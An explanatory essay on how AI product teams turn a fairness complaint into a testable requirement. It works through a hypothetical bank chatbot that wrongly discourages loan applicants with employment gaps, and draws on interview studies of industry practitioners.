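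An analyst then tries to reproduce the fault. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the analyst sends the customer's message 50 times, and the assistant discourages the customer 21 times. This falls to twice when the analyst removes the sentence about parental leave, but is 20 times when the analyst replaces the leave with eight months of travel. The assistant is therefore reacting to the gap in work and not to parenthood, but the fault still affects mostly women, because more of the bank's female customers than male customers mention such a gap.

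Next, the bank has to estimate how many customers the fault has affected. In the past month, 1,200 customers mentioned a recent gap in work to the assistant. Reviewers read a random 200 of those conversations and find that the assistant wrongly discouraged 70 people, or 35%. That suggests it wrongly discouraged about 420 of the 1,200, with a 95% interval of roughly 350 to 490. Among 200 other customers, it wrongly discouraged six, or 3%.

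The harm to each person is serious, and it is easy to miss because a customer who never applies doesn't get a refusal or a notice of reasons. She may borrow from a more expensive lender without learning that the bank would have accepted her.

Teams find this stage difficult. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 more people in the industry. Teams often learned of serious problems from customers or the press. One engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Interviewees struggled to tell whether a complaint was a one-off or part of a wider problem. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 62% said that tools for finding more examples of a fault would be very or extremely useful.

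To find the cause, the bank's analyst changes one part of the system at a time. With the previous version of the model, the assistant discourages the customer in 3 of 50 attempts. With the current version but without the bank's instruction to "encourage customers to apply when their income is stable", it does so once. The provider's latest update apparently made the model interpret "stable" more strictly. The bank can't change the model, but it can rewrite the instruction.

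A team that didn't find the cause of a complaint before choosing a fix could waste a lot of money. The people Holstein and colleagues interviewed described expensive efforts that failed, and often could not work out why a model behaved unfairly. Only 21% of the survey respondents said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. Of those, 73% had collected more training data, which would not fix a badly worded instruction.

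### Writing the requirement

The bank can now write a requirement. The table compares that requirement with what may happen if a manager just tells the team to "be fairer".

| Field | What the bank writes | What can happen with "be fairer" |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour at fault | After customers mention a gap in work, the assistant advises those who qualify to wait, or withholds the link | Engineers give the assistant a warmer tone, and it discourages people more politely |
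| Affected group | Customers with a gap in work during the past year, most of them women | Testers compare male and female names, find no difference and close the complaint |
| Measure | The share of qualifying customers in this group whom the assistant wrongly discourages | The team reports a rise in customer satisfaction |
| Threshold | Below 3%, the rate found among other customers | A fall from 35% to 25% counts as success |
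| Owner | The assistant's product manager, who can change the instructions and stop a release | Engineers leave it to the compliance staff, who can't edit the instructions |
| Deadline | A stopgap within 2 days and a full fix within 14 | New features come first every month |
| Test after the fix | At most 6 failures in 400 new test conversations, and again in 400 live ones a month later | Somebody sends the customer's message once, gets the link and declares the fault fixed |

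The careless test in the last row would have passed 58% of the time before any fix, because the assistant answered properly in 29 of the analyst's 50 attempts.

The bank allows only 6 failures in 400 conversations so that a bad assistant is unlikely to pass by luck. An assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 3% would average 12 failures, and its chance of having 6 or fewer is just under 5%. One with a true rate of 1% would pass about 89% of the time. A stricter limit would let through fewer bad fixes but reject more good ones.

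The deadline depends on how many people the problem affects. The assistant wrongly discourages 420 customers a month, so each week of delay affects about 100 more. Until the problem is fixed, a fixed message with the bank's actual conditions and the link appears whenever someone mentions a gap in work.

Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, argue for this kind of precision. They would replace "the system should be usable" with a measurable requirement, such as a time limit for completing a task. To choose a threshold, they suggest asking what kinds of failure can occur, what consequences each would have, and what rate of each would be acceptable, and to whom. They recognise that teams often can't set an exact figure early in a project, so they propose broad quality levels that rise with each release. The bank could accept 10% for its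 stopgap and require 3% for the full fix.

Their argument rests on experience and earlier research, and they did not test whether teams that write such requirements build fairer products. But vagueness does seem to be common. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) lists vague or overly general requirements among the recurring difficulties in the research on AI projects.

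### The fix, the check and the reply

The bank's engineers replace the instruction about stable income with the actual lending conditions. Blocking the phrase "more established" would have been quicker, but the assistant would probably have found another way to say it.

Holstein and colleagues found that several teams preferred local patches because a deeper change might have side effects. Some patches created new unfairness, for example when censoring certain outputs harmed particular groups of users. Others worked well. One team's image-captioning software kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional". This made the captions less informative but stopped the mislabelling.

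The bank's fix could make the assistant encourage everybody, so that people who earn too little apply and get refused. The team therefore also tests the assistant with 400 invented customers who don't qualify, and checks that it still explains why they don't.

Suppose the fix passes that test but fails the main one, with 11 failures in 400. Most of the 11 involve customers who stopped work to care for a sick parent, a situation the engineers had not considered. They revise the instruction and test it on 400 new conversations, because an instruction tailored to the old ones might work only on those. The revised instruction fails in 4 of them, and the bank releases the change.

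Finally, the bank writes to the customer to explain what went wrong and what it changed, and invites her to apply. It should also contact the other people the assistant wrongly discouraged, at least those who had logged in, since it can identify them and most don't know about the mistake.

The Vector Institute's *Principles in Action Playbook*, a checklist for AI product teams, includes questions about whether a company has a process for concerns it can't resolve immediately, whether someone is responsible for monitoring the model, and whether the company tells users about significant changes. The bank needs all three because the provider's next update could bring the fault back. It therefore repeats the 400-conversation test whenever the model or the instructions change.

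### What studies of practitioners have found

This imaginary bank has a skilled analyst, a manager with the power to stop a release, and logs that its staff may read. Many real teams lack at least one of these. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, that gathered evidence from people who work on AI in companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched research databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new.

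Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only two ran controlled experiments, and three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. Few followed the same people over time. One exception interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

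Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers, and people who care about fairness are probably more willing to be interviewed. Only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues' review gives two figures for studies with American participants, about 80% in one place and 38% in another. All of its authors had published studies of this kind, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

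The review describes progress. In the early studies, staff often found bias by chance or after someone outside the company reported it. Studies since 2023 describe regular procedures for fairness testing and jobs devoted to it. Some companies keep internal databases of the failures that users report, and some employees' performance targets now include documentation. But the later studies relied mostly on interviews with different people at different companies, so the review can't show how common these practices are.

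Lack of training was one of the most frequent obstacles. More than 120 of the papers found that even staff responsible for this work often did not know enough to do it well. Some tried to make a model fair by deleting sex from its data, although other data can reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. At the bank, a tester without training might have compared male and female names but not thought to test an employment gap.

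More than 120 papers also reported that companies gave this work less priority than building and launching products. People who test for fairness often have to work within a schedule and budget that the product team controls. In Holstein and colleagues' survey, only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Those figures are old, but the review found the same complaint in studies from 2024 and 2025. An owner who can't delay a release may be able to do little more than raise concerns.

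The available tools often don't fit the product. Over 100 papers described guidelines or software as too general for daily work. Many fairness toolkits assess a model's predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, and would be little help with a chatbot that talks people out of applying for a loan. The review found 19 papers that proposed something for a particular product, field or stage of development, and the researchers designed many of these with the practitioners who would use them.

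Product teams also had difficulty reaching people outside the company. Experts cost money and have little time, and privacy rules can make it hard to find users from the affected group. Customer support channels, where the loan complaint arrived, are rarely designed to detect unfairness.

For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies, all based in the United States, who had tried involving users in tests for harmful behaviour. Eleven of them then helped the researchers design a report form and two ways of organising such tests.

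Seven of the 12 struggled to turn users' reports into something their team could act on. All 12 said they needed clear figures to persuade managers and colleagues. One had a complicated story instead of a percentage, and a product manager called the work "distracting and counterproductive". The same person said the company would not pay to study neglected communities without large amounts of data, and had no such data because it had never treated those people as users. The bank's estimate of 420 people a month would probably have been better received than the original letter, although both describe the same fault.

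### When only the provider can fix the fault

The bank was lucky that it could fix the fault by rewriting its own instruction. If the fault had been in the model, and the assistant had kept discouraging people whatever the bank wrote, the customer would still have complained to the bank, whose name is on the website. The customer may never have heard of the provider.

This arrangement divides information as well as responsibility between companies. One study in Deng and colleagues' review calls the result an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can't see what its suppliers decided. Deng and colleagues found relatively little research on this problem, which they expect to grow as more companies build products on other companies' models.

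The bank can start by sending the provider its 50 test messages, the model version and the failure rates before and after the update. These are more useful than a complaint because they would let the provider's engineers reproduce the fault in an hour. The test customers are invented, so the bank also avoids most of the privacy problem of sharing real conversations.

While it waits, the bank can use its stopgap message, return to the previous model if the provider still offers it, or pass these conversations to staff. If none of those works well enough, it should stop the assistant from advising on who qualifies. The bank chose to offer the assistant to its customers, so it can't excuse months of bad advice by saying its supplier is investigating.

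The provider may have good reason to hesitate, because another lender that uses the same model may really require a year of unbroken employment. A change that suited the first bank could make the second lender's assistant wrong. The best solution may be to make the model follow each lender's own conditions more closely, which is harder than correcting one answer and needs testing with several lenders.

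The requirement therefore needs an owner at each company. The bank's product manager is responsible for the stopgap and for repeating the test, and a named person at the provider is responsible for the model. A large bank can probably insist on having that named person, but a small credit union may get only an automatic reply. The two companies should settle these responsibilities before signing the contract, which should require the provider to give notice of updates, keep old versions available for a while and answer reports of serious faults by a fixed date.

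### Do companies fix what embarrasses them?

Critics object that companies under outside pressure fix the most embarrassing problems, which may not be the most harmful ones. One early study in the review provides good evidence for this, finding that some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias.

In Deng and colleagues' interviews, eight of the 12 practitioners said that companies prioritize problems raised by certain groups of users. One admitted that a complaint from a large group of researchers at a leading institute would come before the same complaint from a single user at a community college, and attributed this to "yelling power".

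For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies about what had persuaded their employers to invest in responsible AI. All of them mentioned fear of bad press. That fear also led one company to hide its work on these problems, in case a journalist found it inadequate. One practitioner said that well-known issues such as fairness and privacy got plenty of attention, while less familiar ones, such as the effect of AI on workers, got less.

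The people inside a company who want to fix these faults usually lack money and influence, and outside pressure gives them some. Six of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready for persuading coworkers. Five of the 12 practitioners in the 2022 interviews collected quotations from users for the same purpose. One of them worked with engineers who rarely spoke to user researchers, and got to talk to the engineers directly only after presenting evidence of what users experienced.

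Both sides are largely right, because publicity helps get work started but is a poor guide to what to do first. Suppose that in the week of the loan complaint, a screenshot of the assistant insulting a customer spreads online, and the bank finds that this happened twice in 40,000 conversations. The bank should stop the insults, which may take only an afternoon. But if it then spends a month making the assistant more polite, another 420 people, with no striking screenshot to share, will wrongly conclude that they can't get a loan.

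The best protection against this is to estimate how severe and widespread the problem behind every serious complaint is, including complaints that got no publicity. The bank's analysts could use the fuss over the insults to ask for better access to the logs, then search them for quieter faults. None of these interview studies measured whether fixes that follow bad press prevent less harm than other fixes. The people interviewed also want more resources for this work, so they could be expected to value anything that brings in those resources. A company that doubts its own priorities could set aside some of its analysts' time for complaints picked at random, where loud or well-connected customers have no advantage.
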